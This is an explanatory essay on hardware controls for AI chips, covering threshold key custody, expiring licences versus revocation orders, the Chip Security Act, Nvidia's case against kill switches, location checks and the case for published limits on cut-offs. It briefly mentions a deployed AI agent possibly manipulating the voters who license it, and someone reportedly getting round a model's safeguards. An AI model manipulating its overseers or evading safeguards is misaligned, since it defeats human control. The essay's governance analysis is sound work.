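*Resourced Authority*, published in August 2026, examines how a wider group could decide whether to sign. It models a deployed AI agent, such as one that allocates resources on a city's power grid, and the people affected by its work. In each licence period, supporters and opponents contribute a currency that exists only for these decisions. For each side, the mechanism adds the square roots of the contributions and squares the sum, so many small contributions count for more than one large contribution of the same total value.

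In the paper's example, five supporters give 4 units each and score (5 × 2)<sup>2</sup> = 100. One opponent gives 36 units, more than the supporters' combined 20, but scores 36. An agent can start if its supporters' score reaches a minimum and exceeds the opponents' score by a set margin. It needs a smaller margin to continue, so slight shifts in opinion don't repeatedly switch it on and off. A larger margin gives it a larger computing budget, up to a safety ceiling that no vote can raise.

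The formula fails if people can vote more than once. An opponent who split the same 36 units among three false identities would score (3 × √12)<sup>2</sup> = 108, enough to stop the agent. The paper assumes that an outside system verifies identities. It describes the possibility that the agent might manipulate voters as a harder problem and the main open question. The paper also excludes agents that could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, so the model does not suit the training runs that governments would most want to control.

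Even after a perfect vote, the real authority lies with whoever holds the key that signs the licence. *Resourced Authority* suggests a regulator, an escrow agent or a quorum of stakeholders' representatives. If these custodians signed a licence that the voters had rejected, the chip would still accept it, because it can check the signature but not how the decision was made. The custodians could also block an approved licence by refusing to sign it.

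### The power to refuse

The power of a refusal depends on whether signatures keep chips running or shut them off. If t of n key holders must sign, blocking a signature takes n − t + 1 refusals, because that leaves only t − 1 holders to sign.

With expiring licences, t of the n holders must agree to keep a chip on, so n − t + 1 holders can turn it off by refusing to renew. Revocation orders reverse this, because t holders must agree to turn a chip off and n − t + 1 can block the order. If five governments must act unanimously, for example, any one of them can block a revocation order, but under expiring licences any one of them can shut down everybody's chips.

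A unanimity rule can therefore make abuse easier, even though it sounds like a safeguard against it. Under the FlexHEG option of licences that all governments must approve, any one government could stop the chips by withholding approval. If only four out of five governments had to approve, stopping the chips would take two of them, and if only three had to approve, it would take three.

The choice between licences and orders also changes what an attacker gains:

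| | At least t holders compromised | At least n − t + 1 holders unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Expiring licences | Forbidden chips can keep running | Lawful chips stop |
| Revocation orders | An attacker can stop lawful chips | Forbidden chips keep running |

### Five holders, each with a 5% risk

Suppose each of five holders has a 5% chance of being compromised and a separate 5% chance of being unavailable when the authority needs a signature. If all these events are independent, the chance that at least k holders are compromised is the sum, for j from k to 5, of C(5, j) × 0.05<sup>j</sup> × 0.95<sup>5−j</sup>, where C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j holders from five. The same formula gives the chance that at least k are unavailable. If signing requires t holders, an attacker can forge a signature when at least t are compromised, and signing stalls when at least 6 − t are unavailable.

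| Holders who must sign | Chance of forgery | Chance of a stall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

With a single keyholder, the risk of forgery and the risk of stalled signing would each be 5%. Requiring three of five holders to sign makes both about 43 times less likely. Any other threshold reduces one risk but increases the other. Requiring all five makes forgery almost impossible, but signing would stall more than one time in five.

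These figures are for a single signing. If the authority needed a new signature every day, and the holders' availability varied independently from day to day, a three-of-five quorum would have about a one-in-three chance of failing to sign at least once in a year. With monthly signings, the chance would be about 1.4%. Frequent renewals therefore require either very reliable holders or licences that overlap long enough for the authority to retry a failed signing.

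The table also understates the risk of a stall, because an attacker who controls a holder can make that holder refuse. Counting compromised holders as refusals raises the chance of a stall from 0.12% to 0.8% when three of five holders must agree, and from 22.6% to 40% when all five must. With expiring licences and a unanimous quorum, an attacker could stop lawful chips by compromising only one government.

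### Holders who fail together

This calculation is reliable only if holders fail independently. If each of seven crypto officers independently had a 5% chance of missing a ceremony, at least five would be missing about once in 166,000 ceremonies. But the pandemic affected all seven at once, forcing them to attend remotely by the 41st ceremony.

Shared equipment can have a similar effect. PTI had to abandon a new root key when the root's HSMs neared the end of their supported life, and the officers' independence did not prevent this. PTI's policy has since covered two makes of HSM, Keyper and Thales Luna.

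Suppose all five holders of a chip key use the same model of HSM, and there is a 1% chance that somebody finds a flaw that exposes the keys in all of them. The chance of forgery with a three-of-five quorum rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. With a five-of-five quorum, it rises roughly 32,000-fold, from 0.00003% to 1%. Adding holders or raising the threshold does almost nothing to reduce the risk from a flaw that all the HSMs share.

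No supplier should equip t or more of the n holders, because a flaw in its equipment could then give an attacker a quorum. No supplier should equip n − t + 1 or more either, because its failure could then stall the system. In a three-of-five system, both rules limit each supplier to two holders, so at least three suppliers are needed. The same limits would apply to cloud companies and signing software.

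An employer or a country can also connect people who appear independent. If the administrator, witness and controllers at a root ceremony all followed orders from one employer, PTI's one-in-a-million protection would weaken to one in 270, the protection that the officers provide. PTI's office is in Los Angeles, and its August ceremony took place in nearby El Segundo (Branscombe, 2026, *Key change*). A US court could presumably give PTI orders, wherever the officers came from.

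Political alliances are harder to avoid than shared suppliers, because states choose their own allies. If three of five governments always vote together, a three-of-five quorum gives their alliance complete control. Raising the threshold to four prevents the alliance from signing alone, but it can still block a signature, and so can the other two governments if they act together. Under expiring licences, either side could stop every chip in the scheme by withholding renewals.

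No threshold solves this problem for two rival blocs. If one bloc can issue a licence alone, the other cannot use the scheme to restrain it. If both must agree, each can shut down the other's chips by refusing. Joint approval would be easier to accept if it applied only to a small class of decisions, such as very large training runs, and smaller jobs needed no licence. A rival's refusal would then delay a new model without interrupting work at hospitals and banks.

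### What a chip authority would still need

The cryptography for splitting keys is well established, but its use on AI chips is still speculative. *Resourced Authority* presents a mathematical model but only sketches the hardware. A useful prototype would have to produce joint signatures fast enough for millions of chips, replace a holder, and recover after several holders had lost their shares.

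The authority would also need rules for choosing holders. "A quorum of states" does not specify which states, who acts for each of them, or what happens after a coup or a change of alliance. PTI's rules for the internet's root key are more specific. It repeats background checks at least every five years, requires holders of backup shares to prove each year that they still have them, and replaces officers at scheduled ceremonies. For chips, rules would also have to limit how many holders could depend on the same government or supplier.

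Emergencies need separate rules. PTI's policy requires it to be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice and to have a procedure for when too few key-holders are available. Thirty days would be far too slow for chips with one-day licences. An authority might let two of the five holders sign in an emergency, but under the assumptions above this would raise the chance of forgery from 0.12% to 2.3%. An attacker might also create the emergency by blocking the other three holders' connections. A safer emergency power would let two holders extend existing licences for a few days but not license new chips. It would have to exclude chips that the full quorum had decided to stop.

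Owners would need a way to appeal. *Resourced Authority* proposes that a halt should be a pause for review, with due process, instead of an immediate kill switch. Under its proposal, people could also challenge a finding that an agent caused harm and take the case to a slower, more trusted body. Expiring licences make this difficult because the chip stops on schedule even if the appeal is unfinished. The owner would need a temporary licence, and the key holders who refused the renewal might refuse that too. An appeals body could have its own key for issuing short licences with a small computing budget. That would protect owners from a hostile quorum, but thieves could steal this key too.

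## The dispute over Nvidia's exports: who would hold the switch

No group of states has yet agreed to share a key to AI chips. The proposals closest to becoming law come from the US Congress and mainly concern the chips of one American company, Nvidia. If Congress made those chips revocable, the US Commerce Department, or Nvidia acting on its orders, would probably have the power to revoke them.

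### Foster's proposal and Beijing's reaction

In May 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former physicist, outlined two controls for exported AI chips. Location checks would detect smuggling by showing whether a chip had left the country it was sold to. A time-limited operating licence would make smuggled chips useless, because a chip would not start if its owner had no right to it.

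The Chip Security Act, which Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga introduced that month with Foster as a cosponsor, made only the location checks a firm requirement. The original text, in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. It left Foster's other idea for further study. Commerce would have a year to assess additional mechanisms, including "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, and would then have to require any it considered appropriate.

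On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and claims by American experts that the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was already mature.

The regulator published no evidence that the H20 could be shut down remotely, but Nvidia would find it hard to prove that it could not. Nvidia signs the firmware that its chips run, so it could in principle write an update that stopped a chip, although the owner would have to install it. A buyer cannot rule out such an update by inspecting the current firmware.

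### Nvidia's case against a switch

Nvidia replied in August with a public statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company denied that its GPUs contain kill switches and argued that they never should, because a switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It said that good security uses several layers of protection so that no single weakness can shut down a system, and that a kill switch would create such a weakness. Nvidia compared this to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

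Experience in other industries supports much of this. DigiNotar and Microsoft both lost control of signing power they had strong reasons to protect, and a chip authority would be at least as attractive a target. Petrie's thousands of security blocks add many layers of protection against a chip's owner, but they all depend on the same authority for their licences.

The argument is strongest against a switch that responds to an "off" command, which an attacker could forge. It applies less to expiring licences, which have no such command, although an attacker could still destroy the key or block the authority's servers.

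Nvidia also lists devices that use its GPUs, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar, casino machines and game consoles. Most proposals cover only data-centre chips, so they wouldn't affect these devices. A hospital that sends its scans to a data centre for analysis would still be exposed to a shutdown.

The main disagreement is about consent. Nvidia accepts features such as a phone's remote wipe because the user chooses and controls them. Requiring the owner's consent is sensible when a security feature protects the owner from somebody else. Under export controls, however, the owner is the possible adversary, and a smuggler will not consent to a feature that exposes the smuggling. Nvidia's rule would therefore exclude every mechanism that could work against a smuggler, including compulsory location checks that cannot switch anything off.

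### The comparison with the Clipper chip

Nvidia's main historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while keeping a way for officials to listen. It used key escrow, meaning that the government kept copies of the keys:

1. The government split a copy of each chip's secret key into two parts and gave them to two agencies. Neither part was any use alone.
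2. At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a temporary key to encrypt the conversation.
3. The chip encrypted the temporary key with its own secret key and sent the result along with its serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a short number for detecting errors.
4. An official with legal authority to listen would read the serial number, obtain both parts of that chip's key, recover the temporary key and decrypt the call.

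A receiving chip would decrypt a call only if the checksum was correct. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that this check was too weak. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so trying random blocks of data would produce one that passed after about that many attempts. Blaze could do this in under an hour on average. The call would then go through with full encryption, but officials who intercepted it would recover a useless key.

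Nvidia says Clipper's flaws could let malicious parties tamper with the system. Blaze's attack was slightly different, in that it let users escape government control while keeping the encryption. It is more like a smuggler breaking a licence check than a hacker shutting down a hospital. A chip licence could easily avoid Clipper's particular mistake, since nobody can guess a modern digital signature in 65,536 attempts. The general problem is harder to avoid, because the owner of a smuggled chip, like Clipper's users, would have the device in hand, as much time as they liked and a reason to defeat it.

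The two systems also carry different risks. Escrow endangered secrecy, because a thief with both parts of a chip's key could have decrypted calls recorded years earlier. The victims might never have found out, and no later repair would have made those calls private again. Revocation endangers availability, the owner's ability to use the chip. Owners would quickly notice a false revocation, and the authority could usually reverse it, though perhaps too late for someone who depended on the chip in an emergency.

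A licensing authority also doesn't need copies of its users' secrets. In Petrie's main design it holds only its own signing key. The AES variant is closer to Clipper because it uses shared secrets, but a thief who stole the authority's copies could only forge licences, and still couldn't read the owner's data.

Clipper and an off-switch for AI chips both concentrate power in a small set of keys. Clipper split custody of its keys between two agencies of the same government, which did little to reassure anyone who distrusted that government. Few people bought Clipper telephones, and the government gave up the plan within a few years. Nvidia's customers may likewise reject a product because of who holds the keys, even if nobody ever misuses them.

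### Tracking by choice and tracking by law

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Customers choose whether to install it, and it can only read information from the GPU, not change how the GPU works, so it fits Nvidia's rule about consent. It could help an honest company find missing chips, but a smuggler has no reason to install it.

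Three months later, a criminal case strengthened the argument for compulsory checks. US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, and a week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised Chip Security Act (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). The committee voted 42–0 on 26 March (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*). Its chairman, Brian Mast, argued that a country exporting advanced chips needs confidence that they will not reach the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

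The Washington Examiner editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes defendants who allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove labels and attach them elsewhere. It also cites an alleged plot to send 600 restricted Nvidia chips to China. These cases are good evidence for supporters' central claim that a one-time export decision based on documents is weak. They also show that inspectors need something better than labels. A dummy server with a real serial number on its case still cannot sign a message with the key in a real chip's fuses.

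The advocacy group FDD Action endorsed the bill in *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), arguing that technical measures would make export controls more effective and smuggling harder. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

A supporter of Foster's operating licences could accept all the evidence about smuggling and still find tracking inadequate, because by the time a location check fails, the chip may already be in a Chinese data centre where American officials can't seize it. The check would help investigators find the middlemen and refuse their next order, but only a licence would affect the missing chip.

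### What the bill requires and what it leaves open

Huizenga offered a new version on 28 June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The new version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is more flexible than the original and much more cautious about switching chips off.

| | Bill of May 2025 | Amendment of June 2026 |
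|---|---|---|
| Basic requirement | Location verification before export | A mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has been illegally diverted |
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year |
| Examples of acceptable mechanisms | None listed | On-site audits, company statements, location checks by network signal |
| Altering chips acquired illegally | Commerce must study it | No specific mention, but Commerce must examine other methods of preventing unauthorised use that it considers appropriate |
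| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require those it considers appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Kill switches | No mention | Nothing in the section directs Commerce to require them |
| Waiver | None | Possible if the rules unduly burden US competitiveness and meet other conditions |

An exporter might satisfy the amendment without cryptography. It could arrange periodic audits, or an American company that continuously controls the chips could confirm that they were all accounted for. The amendment calls this confirmation an "attestation", but it is a statement by the company rather than a cryptographic signature from a chip.

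The clause on kill switches states that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functions, such as kill switches or geofencing (which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area). Congress would therefore not be ordering Commerce to demand a switch, but the clause is not a ban, though it is easy to misread as one. Whether Commerce could choose to demand a switch is less clear. Another clause preserves its other powers under export-control law, so an official might try to make a switch a condition of an export licence. An opponent would answer that Congress had shown it did not want this.

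Commerce could also keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip that the section covers. Investigators could use this record on its own, but a future revoking authority would also need it to decide which chips should lose their licences. The tracking scheme could therefore become the first half of a system for switching chips off.

The later text does not fully satisfy either side. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post about the committee's March version, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" inspections give smugglers time to move evidence, and argues that inspectors should arrive at random or with very little warning. Rehman also calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment. If the bill became law in December 2026, that would be December 2030, close to the end of the working life of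 many chips sold today.

The June amendment is also weaker than the March version on reporting. Under the March version, Commerce's final rule had to require reports when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, but under the June amendment the rule only "may" require them.

### How a location check works

The most technical option in the amendment is a location check that uses a trusted server, called a landmark, at a known place. The server sends the chip a nonce and measures how long the signed reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds or less proves that whatever signed the reply is no more than 750 kilometres from the server.

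Suppose an exporter has sold chips to a data centre in southern Malaysia, and the landmark is in nearby Singapore. Chips in the data centre can reply within a few milliseconds, while a chip smuggled to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 17. Relaying messages through a computer in Malaysia wouldn't help the smuggler, because the signals would still have to travel to Shenzhen and back. To cheat, the smuggler would have to copy the chip's private key onto the computer in Malaysia. Location checks therefore depend on keeping the same kind of key secret as attestation does.

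A late reply is much weaker evidence, because a busy network or a long cable route can delay a lawful chip's reply. If one check in a thousand failed by accident, each round of checks on a million chips would produce 1,000 false alarms. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that under the March version the Bureau of Industry and Security would need ten more employees, costing $12 million up to 2031. Each of them would have 100 false alarms to investigate per round.

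That might be manageable if officials only had to ask the owners for an explanation. If each failure automatically stopped the chip, 1,000 lawful machines would shut down every round. The estimate of ten employees is also based on an agency that writes rules, processes applications and prepares reports. An authority that had to sign licences day and night, protect its keys and hear appeals would need far more people.

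### The defence bill of December 2026

By July 2026 the Chip Security Act was one of three chip measures heading for the Senate's defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Beijing denounced all three as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

The measures gained momentum in the autumn after revelations about a relationship between Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and a former executive of the data-centre company Megaspeed. US officials have accused the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies, and Huang has denied sharing sensitive information. The Commerce Department responded in November with an interim rule on AI chips, according to Dille (2026), *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*.

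Foster then gave MIT Technology Review a new account of what Nvidia thought of the tracking requirements. He said Nvidia's representatives had never put anything in writing, but their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm Foster's account. Foster sponsors the bill and has an interest in showing that it is practical, but his account is believable because Nvidia's chips already have unique signing keys and its software can already help locate them.

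Even if Foster is right, Nvidia conceded only that tracking is feasible. Its engineers could believe that and still think a kill switch is dangerous. Foster wants more than tracking, and plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, with a check before the chip could connect. That would revive the half of his 2025 proposal that the Chip Security Act left out.

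On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said it would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and require Commerce Department licences for remote access to AI chips. Their report doesn't mention any requirement for remote disablement.

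On 8 December the bill still had to pass the House, which might vote that week, and then the Senate, before going to the president for signature. Negotiators had already softened at least one of the other chip measures, so the final rules on tracking may differ from Huizenga's June wording.

The licence for remote access would let the United States restrict Chinese companies that rent GPUs abroad, without changing the chips. An operating licence would therefore matter most for chips that a hostile owner already has.

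### American power over other countries' chips

An export ban gives the United States power over unsold chips. Remote disablement would extend that power to chips that foreign buyers have already paid for and built services around. The researcher Miles Kellerman argues that it would shift power to the United States. If he is right, the shift would grow with every sale, because Washington could disable more chips.

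America's allies have begun to worry about this kind of dependence too. In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, said Europe wanted to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over its critical systems. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) describes a Commission proposal to sort cloud and AI services into four levels of assurance. The highest would require a supply chain free of interference from outside Europe, and public bodies would have to use the higher levels for sensitive work.

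Chavez doubts that European ownership would solve the problem, because a European cloud company may still rely on American chips, software and updates. Revocable chips would make this objection much stronger. A European company could own the building, employ the staff and train its own model, but if its chips needed an American signature every day, it would still depend on the US government.

The US government can already cut off many foreign users through sanctions and export controls. Karim Khan, prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email after the US sanctioned him. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including those from allied countries, from using its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after somebody reportedly found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic complied by disabling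 the models for everyone, and the government later reversed the order.

A government that would take two models away from every foreigner at once might also use a chip switch too broadly. Losing chips would be worse, though. A European hospital that cannot use an American company's model can run a different one on its own machines, but not if the chips in those machines are switched off too.

### Published limits on cut-offs

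Chavez does not expect the United States to give up its power to cut countries off, and proposes that it publish binding limits instead. The government could cut off an ally or trusted partner only for stated reasons, such as diverting technology to banned users, evading sanctions or stealing a model's weights. The partner would get notice and a chance to correct the problem, except in narrowly defined emergencies. The government would have to say which legal power it was using, so that nobody could present the cut-off as a company's own decision. It would try lesser measures first, and essential services such as health care would keep running even during a full cut-off.

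Chavez is mainly concerned with cloud and AI services, but the rules would also suit an authority that licenses chips. The government can currently revoke an export licence "in whole or in part, without notice". If it could revoke operating licences the same way, a hospital might not learn of the decision until its chips stopped working.

Advance notice could give an owner time to finish a large training run. If chips had one-day licences and owners were entitled to 30 days' notice, the authority would have to sign 30 more licences for an owner it already wanted to stop. It could reduce the risk by granting licences that allowed only small jobs during the notice period, which would also protect a hospital better than a simple delay.

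Making the promise last is harder. Chavez points out that the laws allowing cut-offs are permanent, while a president can cancel a restraint that exists only in an executive order. The Trump administration has called its promise to keep supplying chips to the United Arab Emirates "ironclad", but it is not a law. Chavez therefore wants Congress to eventually write the limits into law.

The US government used to deliberately degrade the civilian signal from the Global Positioning System. It stopped in 2000, and in 2007 it committed to building future satellites without the ability to do so, so foreign users no longer had to rely only on Washington's restraint. Nvidia similarly argues that GPUs should not have an off-switch. For an ally worried about losing access, the absence of a switch is a stronger assurance than any published rule, but it also means that smuggled chips can't be switched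 off.

Published limits would also do little for China, because Chavez would apply them only to allies and partners that meet security commitments, and an adversary would doubt any promise that Congress could repeal. Shared custody of the key could give other states a real veto, but American lawmakers who want to deny chips to China are unlikely to offer China a share.

Companies can also control an off-switch. Chavez gives the example of SpaceX, which limited Ukraine's use of its Starlink satellite service without an order from Washington. If Nvidia ran the licensing service for its own chips, foreign owners would need protection from its commercial decisions as well as from the US government. They would also need to know whether Nvidia or the government had made each decision.

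### Whether fear of a switch helps Chinese chipmakers

Nvidia warns that kill switches would "fracture trust in U.S. technology", and Chavez expects that some allies will eventually choose Chinese AI systems if Washington does not limit its powers. Both predictions are plausible, but there is little evidence for either.

Beijing's summons is the most direct evidence that talk of a switch can affect Nvidia's business. When the regulator questioned Nvidia, it cited American proposals that had not yet become law. Chinese officials may have genuinely feared a shutdown. They may also have wanted a reason to steer companies towards domestic chips, or a bargaining point in trade talks.

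Fear of a switch is also hard to separate from export bans as a reason for China to develop its own chips. China had strong reasons to do so as soon as the United States began refusing to sell it the best ones. Tang and Tran found that the decision to allow H200 sales did not appear to change China's push for its own hardware. If more supply did not slow that push, a promise never to install a switch might not slow it much either. An 18-month ban on Blackwell chips would probably encourage Chinese chipmakers more than a location check on chips that Chinese companies cannot legally buy.

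The smuggling cases suggest that some buyers in China want Nvidia's chips enough to accept considerable legal risk. If a chip could stop working a month after delivery, they may become less willing to take that risk, which is what supporters of licences hope for. Nvidia would lose demand both from smugglers' customers and from lawful customers who switch to Huawei, but only the loss of lawful customers would work against American policy.

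Russian websites moved to state certificates late and only partially, which suggests that people respond more to actual cut-offs than to the possibility of one. But replacing a data centre's chips takes much longer than replacing a certificate, so a cautious government might start replacing them before anyone had used the switch.

Better evidence would come from buyers who are free to buy both American and Chinese chips, perhaps in the Gulf or South-East Asia. If they bought fewer Nvidia chips after a licensing rule, while prices and supply stayed about the same, that would support Nvidia's warning. The tracking rules could provide an early test, but only of how buyers react to being tracked.

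### A kill switch for models

The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill of July 2026, has a similar name to the mechanism Nvidia opposes, but it applies to developers and their models rather than to chips.

The June order to Anthropic shows why that can be simpler. Anthropic ran the two models on computers it controlled, so it could withdraw them without tracking any hardware or adding a lock to anyone's chips. Its customers' own machines kept working. A developer can also stop one dangerous model and leave the rest available, whereas revoking a chip's operating licence stops it from running harmless models too.

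A duty on developers to switch off a model works only while they control it. Once somebody has downloaded open weights or stolen secret ones, the developer cannot switch off those copies. An authority that licensed chips could still stop the machines running them, if it knew which machines they were and the owners had not bypassed the chips' licensing controls.
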